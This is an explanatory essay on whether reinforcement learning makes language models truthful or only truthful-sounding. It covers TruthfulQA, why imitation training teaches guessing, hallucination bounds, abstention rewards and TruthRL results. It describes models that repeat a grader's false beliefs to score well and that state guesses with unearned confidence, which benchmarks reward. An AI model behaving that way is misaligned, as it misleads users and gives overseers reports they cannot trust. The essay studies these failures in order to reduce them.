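# Can reinforcement learning make a language model truthful, or only make it sound truthful, and how could one tell?

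## What is the difference between truthful output and a truthful style?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it to answer questions. Imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), makes the model more likely to produce example answers that someone has supplied. Reward training, or reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, has the model write its own answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Either method can produce answers that read as careful and factual, but it is harder to check whether their content depends on anything the model has learned about the world.

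Suppose three fine-tuned models are asked for the capital of Australia. All three answer "Canberra" in the same measured tone, and a thousand more questions of that difficulty would reveal no difference between them. They could still have different policies, a policy being the rule that turns a prompt into probabilities over answers. A model with a *style policy* reproduces the form of truthful answers, but its knowledge does not determine their content. A model with a *human-predicting policy* gives the answer that the labeller or grader would give or accept. A model with an *honest policy* reports what it takes to be true, including how uncertain it is.

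Suppose all three policies are asked for something none of them has learned, such as the birth year of a village's first schoolteacher. The style policy answers "1847" because good answers to such questions contain a year. The honest policy answers "I don't know". The human-predicting policy gives a plausible year if the grader will not check it, but admits ignorance if the grader marks down unsupported dates.

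The three models' answers differ in another way when the question involves a popular misconception. Suppose all three have learned from medical text that cracking one's knuckles does not cause arthritis. The honest policy says so, while the human-predicting policy repeats the myth if its grader believes it. The style policy might well answer correctly too, but only because it imitates truthful answers to questions that sound like folklore, and those answers are usually debunkings. It would then also reject the true claim that bananas ripen faster in a paper bag.

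These are idealised cases, and a real model may follow one policy on chemistry and another on politics. The three cases matter because the same training answers can fit all of them.

### Truthful, honest, calibrated

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out definitions that keep the speaker's beliefs apart from the facts. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
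- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. The reverse does not follow, since a system can state truths it does not believe. All three properties come in degrees. A system that states nothing is trivially truthful and honest, so anyone measuring these properties also has to measure informativeness.

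In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans distinguishes truthfulness from honesty with an example. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead answers "round" because that scores better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

Calibration is a further property, which holds when a share p of the claims made with confidence p are true. A model can be calibrated without being truthful or honest. If it attaches "70% sure" to every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is calibrated but still gives many false answers. And if its internal state separates near-certain answers from guesses, it misreports that state by giving them all the same 70%. Calibration can also be missing when the other properties hold. The flat-Earth believer who is certain and says so is still honest, and the quiz-taker who adds "60%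 sure" to answers that are all correct is still truthful.

Some false statements count more heavily against a model than others. Evans and colleagues single out negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to recognise this. Hilton, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, treats these as clear failures of alignment because the model could have avoided them, whereas other falsehoods may only reflect a lack of capability. By this standard, the model that answers "1847" is at fault for stating a guess flatly if it could have recognised it as a guess, but not for lacking the year.

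Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because an inspector can compare a statement with the world without any theory of machine belief. A rule that demands only honesty also has a loophole, because if training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Their preference seems right for regulation, but a truthfulness score measures only the answer, and the three policies above differ in what produces it.

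### What could it mean for a model to know something?

Evans asks whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, knows that the answer to a question is "Yes" if it accurately predicts that a scientist would answer "Yes" and a layperson "No". The information is somewhere in the model, but it is less clear that the model represents "Yes" as the true answer, rather than only representing what different people would say.

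Evans and colleagues expect a good procedure for ascribing beliefs to a system to meet two conditions, though they do not commit to a particular procedure. The ascribed beliefs should predict what the system does when it acts competently, and they should correspond in some natural way to the computations that cause its behaviour. Looking at outputs can help check only the first condition.

A rough test for that condition is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question twenty times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, then grouping the answers by meaning, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same claim. If nineteen of the twenty agree, the model has a settled answer. If the schoolteacher's birth year comes out as 1847, then 1832, then 1861, the model can produce the right kind of answer but has no particular year settled.

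The test is fairly good at detecting missing facts but poor at detecting insincerity. A model that predicts what humans would say could repeat the arthritis myth twenty times out of twenty, even if it had learned the correct fact. The test therefore needs varied prompts, such as a rephrased question, a request for the answer a rheumatology textbook would give, or a question about what a doctor should tell a patient who cracks their knuckles. If the correct fact turns up reliably under several of these and shapes the model's answers to related questions, it is reasonable to say, but only as shorthand, that the model knows it, even when a casual prompt brings out the myth. In *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark discussed below, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) remarked that interpretability research could not yet settle systematically whether a model "knows" an answer in this sense.

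### What the two kinds of training optimise

Pretraining, the long initial stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and a description of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of that model, gives the name and his dates in office, then stops. Both answers contain the correct name, and the visible difference between them is in form, which is one reason form is such weak evidence of truthfulness.

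Imitation training keeps the pretraining objective and changes the text. Someone assembles a dataset D of prompts x with good answers y, and the training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the log-probability of those answers:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. A model does best on this objective when it matches the frequencies in the data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this is a problem, because developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

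Reward training needs a score r(x, y) for each answer. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for imitation training and then ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt. The reward model learned to give the preferred output in each pair a higher score, and the difference between the two scores represented the log-odds of the preference. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a reward model that copied their judgement perfectly would have given the language model a noisy target.

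The language model then writes answers of its own, and training pushes up the expected score minus a cost:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The model π_θ now generates the answers y, and the dataset D supplies only the prompts. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood after imitation training. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it was fitted on, and because without it the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Where a fixed rule checks each answer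 against a known solution, reward-model accuracy is mostly no longer a concern, and some recent work drops the penalty altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use in their derivation. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives the arthritis myth 80% and the correct answer 20%, and the scorer gives the correct answer 1 and the myth 0. With β = 1, the correct answer rises to about 40%. With β = 0.25, it rises to about 93%. If the scorer mistakenly gives the myth 1 and the correct answer 0, β = 0.25 raises the myth to 99.5%. Neither the imitation objective nor the reward objective contains a term for truth or for what the model knows. Truth affects imitation training through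 the choice of examples, and reward training through the scorer.

Three algorithms come up throughout the literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), scores the model's samples and clips the objective so that shifting probabilities too far in one update doesn't increase it further. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same question and makes each more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the group's average. DPO (direct preference optimisation), from Rafailov and colleagues, uses no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one in a fixed set of pairs. PPO and GRPO train on what the model currently writes, while DPO learns from comparisons that people made before training began.

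### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

TruthfulQA is the best-known early evidence that a language model's training can work against truth. Lin and colleagues built it around "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely under the distribution of the model's training text. GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it had learned that distribution well, whereas it made multiplication errors because it hadn't learned the distribution well enough.

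TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly over several random samples, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write the other 380, which they did not test. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" passed. Human judges therefore also marked whether each answer was informative. A human participant with internet access gave 94% true answers, and the best model gave 58%.

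The percentages that Lin and colleagues report for GPT-3, by number of parameters, were:

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

Truthfulness falls steadily with size. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models having a better grasp of what people write, including myths. The decline could also arise because the questions were picked to trip up the largest model. Results on the 380 untested questions partly support this explanation. The average truth score still drops from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 for the third, but it rises slightly to 0.284 for the largest. However, GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that played no part in the filtering,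 also did worst at its largest size, which is evidence against selection explaining the whole decline. When the researchers changed one to three words per question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family.

However, the last column shows that the share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed after the smallest model. Much of the small models' gain in truthfulness came from not answering the question.

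Results from the "helpful" prompt, which encouraged truthful answers, support a similar point about style. The prompt nearly tripled the largest model's share of true answers but added only about three percentage points to the share that were both true and informative. Most of the gain came from the model declining to answer. If it had declined at random, the share of true and informative answers would have dropped to about 12%, but it rose slightly. This hints that the model was more likely to decline when it didn't have the right answer, but the prompt may also have changed the answers it did give, and these totals cannot separate the two effects.

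The inverse trend was specific to the models of that time. InstructGPT and newer models from Anthropic and DeepMind became more truthful with size at the upper end, though the Anthropic model showed the inverse trend again if it had not been trained to behave as though it had been given a prompt for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Lin and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was a less promising route to truthfulness than fine-tuning on something other than the imitation of web text. The easiest way to follow that advice is to train a model to imitate carefully chosen true answers, which removes many of the myths but can also teach the model to guess.

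## Why does imitating good answers teach a model to guess?

A true answer can be a bad example to copy if the person who wrote it knew something that the model does not. Researchers have made this argument since 2021, usually under the name "behaviour cloning", which is another term for imitation training. Call the writer's extra knowledge h. The training data contain the writer's answer x but not h, so the model has to average over everything the writer might have known:

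$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

P(h) is the probability the model assigns to each possible piece of knowledge h, and P(x | h) is the probability that someone with that knowledge would write x. The best imitator gives each answer x with probability P(x) = Σₕ P(h) P(x | h), which is equivalent to picking an h with probability P(h) and then answering as someone who had observed it. People who have looked something up tend to state it plainly, so the model states its guess plainly too.

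Suppose the writers answer questions about birthdays, giving the correct date 95% of the time and "I don't know" the other 5%. The model has learned nothing about these people, so it assigns all 365 dates equal probability. It imitates the writers best by saying "I don't know" 5% of the time and otherwise naming a random date, which makes 0.95 × 364/365, or 94.7%, of its answers wrong. A model that said "I don't know" 95% of the time and guessed the other 5% would be far more honest but a worse imitator. Its average loss (the negative log-probability of the writers' answers) would be 8.45, against 5.80 for the model that usually guesses. Training therefore favours guessing, even though every example is true.

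Developers could in principle fix this by putting everything the writer knew into the prompt, but people rely on too much unstated knowledge to include it all. If the developers leave something out, the model fills the gap with a guess and doesn't indicate that it has guessed.

Imitation can also teach a model to say "I don't know" when it does know, for example when it knows a birthday that the writers don't. This is usually less dangerous than guessing, but it hides what the model can do. The mismatch can involve skills as well as facts. Writers who are good at mental arithmetic seldom use a calculator, and a model that copies them will use one just as seldom, even if its own arithmetic is poor.

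### How many errors a good fit implies

The birthday example assumes a model that has learned nothing about the people. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more general bound, which holds even if the training text contains no errors. They relate writing statements to the easier task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. The model serves as the judge, and a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_judge is the share of items it misjudges, the share of errors in its own writing satisfies

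$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with the total the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, the model could reduce its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

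The birthday model shows where the factor of two comes from. It gives each date a probability of 0.95/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge it rejects every date and accepts only "I don't know". That is correct for all the random errors but wrong for 95% of the valid half, so err_judge is 47.5%. Each question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%, and δ is zero. Doubling err_judge and subtracting these two terms gives a bound of 94.5%, close to the actual error rate of 94.7%.

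For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also connect the error rate to how often each fact appears in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of observations seen only once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. The theorem subtracts some corrections from this minimum, which matter for small datasets. The sampling correction works out to about 12 percentage points at a million training examples and 1.5 at a hundred million.

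This doesn't make false answers inevitable. A model that says "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ and fits the text badly. The bound therefore applies to base models, as they come out of pretraining, and fine-tuning could in principle remove the errors by giving up some of the fit. The bound also doesn't settle whether something inside the model distinguishes its guesses from its settled answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. By the repeated-sampling test, the model seems to have had no settled answer, though a reader couldn't tell that from any one reply.

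### Is reward training the only remedy?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation makes the problem worse. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, an example answer of "sci-fi" teaches the model to report what it has stored. But the correct answer "Solo" teaches the model to produce titles it hasn't stored if the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off. Schulman proposed using imitation to teach the model phrases for expressing doubt, and reward training to teach it when to use them.

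Goldberg (2023) made this argument at length and drew a stronger conclusion. He limits it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, not requests to summarise a supplied text or write a story. When an example contains an unknown fact, the model may simply memorise it, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If the model generalises instead, it learns to make things up. Goldberg says that developers cannot avoid such examples, because they don't know what the model knows, and that reward training is therefore required. Under reward training, a model that invents answers will score badly in the long run. He concedes that reward training cannot reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some imitation may have to come first.

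The weak step is the claim about what developers can know. They can question the model before they fine-tune it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B, sampling 12 answers to each trivia question and counting the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned the model by imitation on three versions of the data:

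- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly abstained on unfamiliar test questions.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, it abstained at a similar rate whether or not it was familiar with the question.

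The random version shows that the examples of abstention have to be for questions that this particular model can't answer. When they are, plain imitation teaches the model to abstain on roughly the right questions, so Goldberg's claim is too strong if "reward training" means algorithms such as PPO.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on a set of questions, half of them unknown to the model. When all the labels were true answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When the unknown half was labelled "I don't know" instead, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. That seems a good trade for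 most purposes, although the model could presumably have correctly answered some of the questions it declined. A method called R-Tuning is based on the same kind of relabelling.

Goldberg could reply that relabelling is reinforcement learning, since he counts any method that uses an external scoring function. Relabelling needs one to compare the model's sampled answers with the truth. His claim holds under that definition, but it becomes a claim about feedback, that the training signal has to depend on what the model itself gets right.

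Reward training can also teach guessing. Kang and colleagues used PPO to train models that could either answer or abstain, with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the models increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, they increasingly abstained. The KL penalty can also make guessing harder to correct, because it penalizes a correction as much as a harmful change of the same size. Moving the birthday model from 5% to 95% abstention incurs a penalty of 2.65β.

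There is a further problem when the score comes from a reward model, which may have to judge facts it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, some of which contained true facts that were unfamiliar to it. It greatly overestimated the accuracy of unfamiliar answers. They trained another on samples from Llama 2 7B, the network on which the reward model was also built. What was unfamiliar to the reward model was then unfamiliar to the writer as well, and so was mostly wrong and scored low. The table gives the share of true facts in the models' longer texts after each kind of training:

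| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47% | 45% |
| Reward training, GPT-3.5 samples | 53% | 54% |
| Reward training, own samples | 64% | 80% |

Reward training did better than imitation with both reward models, but how much better depended on whether the reward model gave low scores to claims it couldn't assess. When it did, the fine-tuned model tended to say less about obscure subjects. For example, it described a puppet series as "short films featuring puppets", while the imitation-trained model described a furry yellow dog and his owner Jimmy.

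### Copying a better-informed source

In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Under the behaviour-cloning argument, this is close to the worst case, because ChatGPT knows much more than the models imitating it. Goldberg predicted that such models would make up facts, and that they would also decline to answer questions they could have answered, copying ChatGPT.

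For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of this kind with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, mainly on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The training had also brought the models' style closer to ChatGPT's. The original LLaMA model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, while the model trained on the most imitation data did so in 81%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

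Imitation reduced factual accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to sound well informed without learning the facts, and that raters without expertise or much time won't notice.

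The drop in scores is weaker evidence that the training taught the models to guess. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between chatty training data and terse test questions caused some of the declines. When they instead trained the models on 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test, the scores rose to 22% and 27%. This rise is compatible with the behaviour-cloning argument, even though ChatGPT still had more knowledge than the models. The benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses more often can score higher, and these scores can't separate better recall from more guessing.

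*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison, in which the format stays fixed and only the source of the facts changes. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from its own knowledge and once with retrieved documents. The score was the percentage of individual claims that a reference source supported. The biographies written with retrieval scored 55.4, and those written without it scored 39.1. However, a model fine-tuned to imitate the retrieval biographies scored 35.7 when it had to write without documents, while one fine-tuned on the model's own unaided biographies scored 37.9. The model trained on the better biographies made about two more errors per biography and had almost the same number of correct claims.

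The 2.2-point gap is small, but the same pattern was much stronger with DPO. When the researchers used the retrieval biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers, the score fell to 23.5, with 35 false claims per biography. When they took both answers from the unaided model and preferred the more accurate one, the score was 41.6. Comparing answers doesn't help if the preferred one is better because of something the model can't know.

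### Do unknown facts also damage known ones?

The harm described so far affects questions that the model couldn't answer anyway, but Gekhman and colleagues also found harm on questions that it could answer. They sampled PaLM 2-S's answers to each question under ten different prompts and called a fact "unknown" if the correct answer never appeared. They varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data and tested the model on questions outside that data.

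The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no damage. The damage came as the model went on to learn them. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes, and its accuracy on the questions that the base model had answered most reliably dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple linear fit captured most of the variation:

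$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model was learning a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. The harm also appeared on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, which supports this explanation. For example, fine-tuning on where places are could hurt answers about who founded a company. The behaviour-cloning argument doesn't by itself predict this result, because an ideal imitator would still answer correctly when it knew the fact and guess when it didn't.

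Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, that new facts interfere with the storage of similar old ones. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B to assign invented places to countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name. With 10,000 realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 percentage points from its peak, compared with 2.1 points with codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. Replacing one or two tokens of the realistic names with codes gave results in between.

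If the damage came only from practice in answering unknown questions, names and codes should have done about equal harm. The difference between them counts against the habit explanation, though perhaps not decisively, because a model could learn to guess about codes without also guessing about things that look like cities. Interference seems to be the better-supported explanation for the loss of known facts. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only facts that the model used to get right. The experiments by Kang and colleagues are more direct evidence on whether imitation teaches a model to guess at facts it never had.

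### What if the model imitates its own answers?

If the gap between demonstrator and model causes the guessing, an obvious remedy is to train the model on its own answers. Lin and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B in the FLAME experiments, replacing human answers to factual requests with answers the pretrained model had written. The biography score rose from 44.7 to 49.5, and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

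This removes the hidden knowledge h but not the guesses the model already makes. The pretrained 70B model scored 53.1 when the researchers showed it five example biographies, so training on its own answers had not made it more accurate. Keeping only the correct samples helps, but it also keeps lucky guesses, which look the same as answers the model knew. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options passes the filter a quarter of the time.

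In on-policy distillation, now a common alternative to ordinary imitation, the student model writes an answer, a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token of that answer, and the student shifts towards them. The student therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes, which fixed examples may never contain. Theoretical work also supports learning by interaction when the teacher is a noisy version of a good expert. The number of examples needed can then grow only polynomially with the length of the task, while learning from the teacher's finished texts can require exponentially many.

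Noise is a different problem from ignorance, though, and a teacher that knows more than the student brings the hidden knowledge back. This can happen even when both are the same network. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2026 method, SDFT, whose teacher is the model with an expert's demonstration in its prompt, which the student doesn't see. (The self-distillation that they use themselves, which cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, works on fixed training text and not on the student's own answers.)

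Whether the student learns to guess then depends on the direction in which training measures the mismatch. Ordinary imitation averages over the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation, in the form that SDFT uses, averages over the student's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{T}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where π_T is the teacher. Take a teacher that knows everyone's birthday and gives 94.9% to the right date, 5% to "I don't know" and 0.1% to all the other dates together. A student that knows none of the birthdays and imitates this teacher in the ordinary way abstains 5% of the time, as before. Under the on-policy objective, each wrong date is very expensive, because the teacher gives it almost no probability, and the best student abstains about 98% of the time. On birthdays that the student does know, the same objective has it answer about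 95% of the time. Its abstentions then follow its own knowledge, which is what ordinary imitation fails to achieve.

This depends on the teacher sometimes saying "I don't know" when it knows the answer, which is usually undesirable. If the teacher gives "I don't know" a probability of one in a million, the best student names a date 99.9% of the time. Real teachers won't have such simple probabilities either, so the calculation shows only that on-policy distillation can avoid teaching the student to guess. This is possible because the student writes its own answers and the teacher's log-probability serves as their score. By the definitions used here, that makes on-policy distillation closer to reward training than to imitation, and whether it produces honesty or guessing depends on the score that "I don't know" receives.

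## Can a reward make truthfulness the best policy, and does training on it work?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

This beats the 0 points for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if c = 1, and more than 75% sure if c = 3. Suppose c = 1 and the model can narrow the village schoolteacher's birth year down to twenty equally likely years. A guess then has a 5% chance of being right and loses 0.9 points on average. Answering "Canberra" with 99% confidence gains an average of 0.98 points.

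If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns w, and abstaining earns a, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (a − w)/(1 − w). If a grader scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, a equals w, so this threshold is zero and the best policy is to guess every time.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) suggest setting the penalty according to the use, with 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 requires the model to be 99% sure before answering. A penalty of zero gives the usual reward for correctness alone.

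Strictly, p is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. If the grader has the facts right, the best policy is to say what is probably true and otherwise abstain. But a model scores best by repeating the arthritis myth if the grader believes it. This problem matters most when the score comes from people's preferences. The formula also describes only the best policy, which training may not find.

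### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks set the threshold at zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims.

Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. A method that turns wrong answers into abstentions doesn't raise these scores, and it lowers them if it also gives up some lucky guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more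 than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. With c = 1, o4-mini would score below −50%.

They propose stating the penalty in the question, by instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A benchmark can create the same incentive by giving no points for a wrong answer and partial credit of t for abstaining. For example, 75% credit for "I don't know" is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer.

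The model needs to see the penalty for errors. If the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model does best in every case, because a cautious model does worse when errors carry no penalty and a bold one does worse when each error loses 9 points. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do best at every setting by comparing its confidence with the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it by raising the threshold t and checking that the model abstains more and that the answers it still gives are more often right. A model that only learned to say "I don't know" more often when the stakes sound high would fail the second check.

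Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the choice of methods by trying a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty in the prompt, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, although at a penalty of zero the researchers replaced the abstention step with one that picked the better of the two answers. The experiment supports their claim about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from benchmarks.

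### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used c = 1 as a training reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. They call this a ternary reward and compare it with a binary one, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had a larger language model compare each answer with a reference.

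The prompt instructed the models to say "I don't know" if they were unsure. Llama did so on about 15% of questions before training, so the reward had some abstentions to reinforce.

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of two answers, one an abstention and the other false:

- The ternary reward gives them 0 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1. Training makes the abstention more likely.
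- The binary reward gives both of them −1. Neither is better than average, so the model learns nothing about which to prefer.

In a larger group, the ternary reward raises the probability of abstaining whenever false answers outnumber correct ones. With five false answers, two correct ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.375, so abstaining, which earns 0, is above average. With five correct and two false, the average is +0.375 and abstaining is below it. GRPO therefore applies the 50% threshold to each question using the model's current samples to estimate p, so nobody has to label what the model knows.

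The table gives Llama's results without access to documents, averaged over CRAG and three benchmarks not used in training (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Llama 3.1 8B | False | Correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Imitation (SFT) | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% | 25% |
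| R-Tuning | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% | 37% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 26% |
| Binary reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% | 37% |
| Ternary reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% | 60% |

Training with the ternary reward barely changed the share of correct answers, so nearly all the improvement came from replacing false answers with abstentions. If the prompted model had reached the same abstention rate by declining questions at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen to about 19%. The trained model answered 31% correctly, which means it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Training with the binary reward produced more correct answers but eliminated abstention.

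Wei and colleagues emphasise a score they call truthfulness, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones. This equals the average ternary reward, so a high score mainly confirms that the training optimised what it was meant to. The separate shares are more informative, and they also show how much the ranking depends on the penalty. At c = 3, the ternary-trained Llama would score −30.5, while a model that always abstains would score 0, so a developer who minds errors that much would have to train with a larger penalty.

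### Was imitation given a fair chance?

The main imitation method in the comparison was R-Tuning, which relabels unknown questions. With Qwen, it gave slightly fewer false answers than TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many correct ones (9.8% against 18.6%), because it abstained on 79% of the questions.

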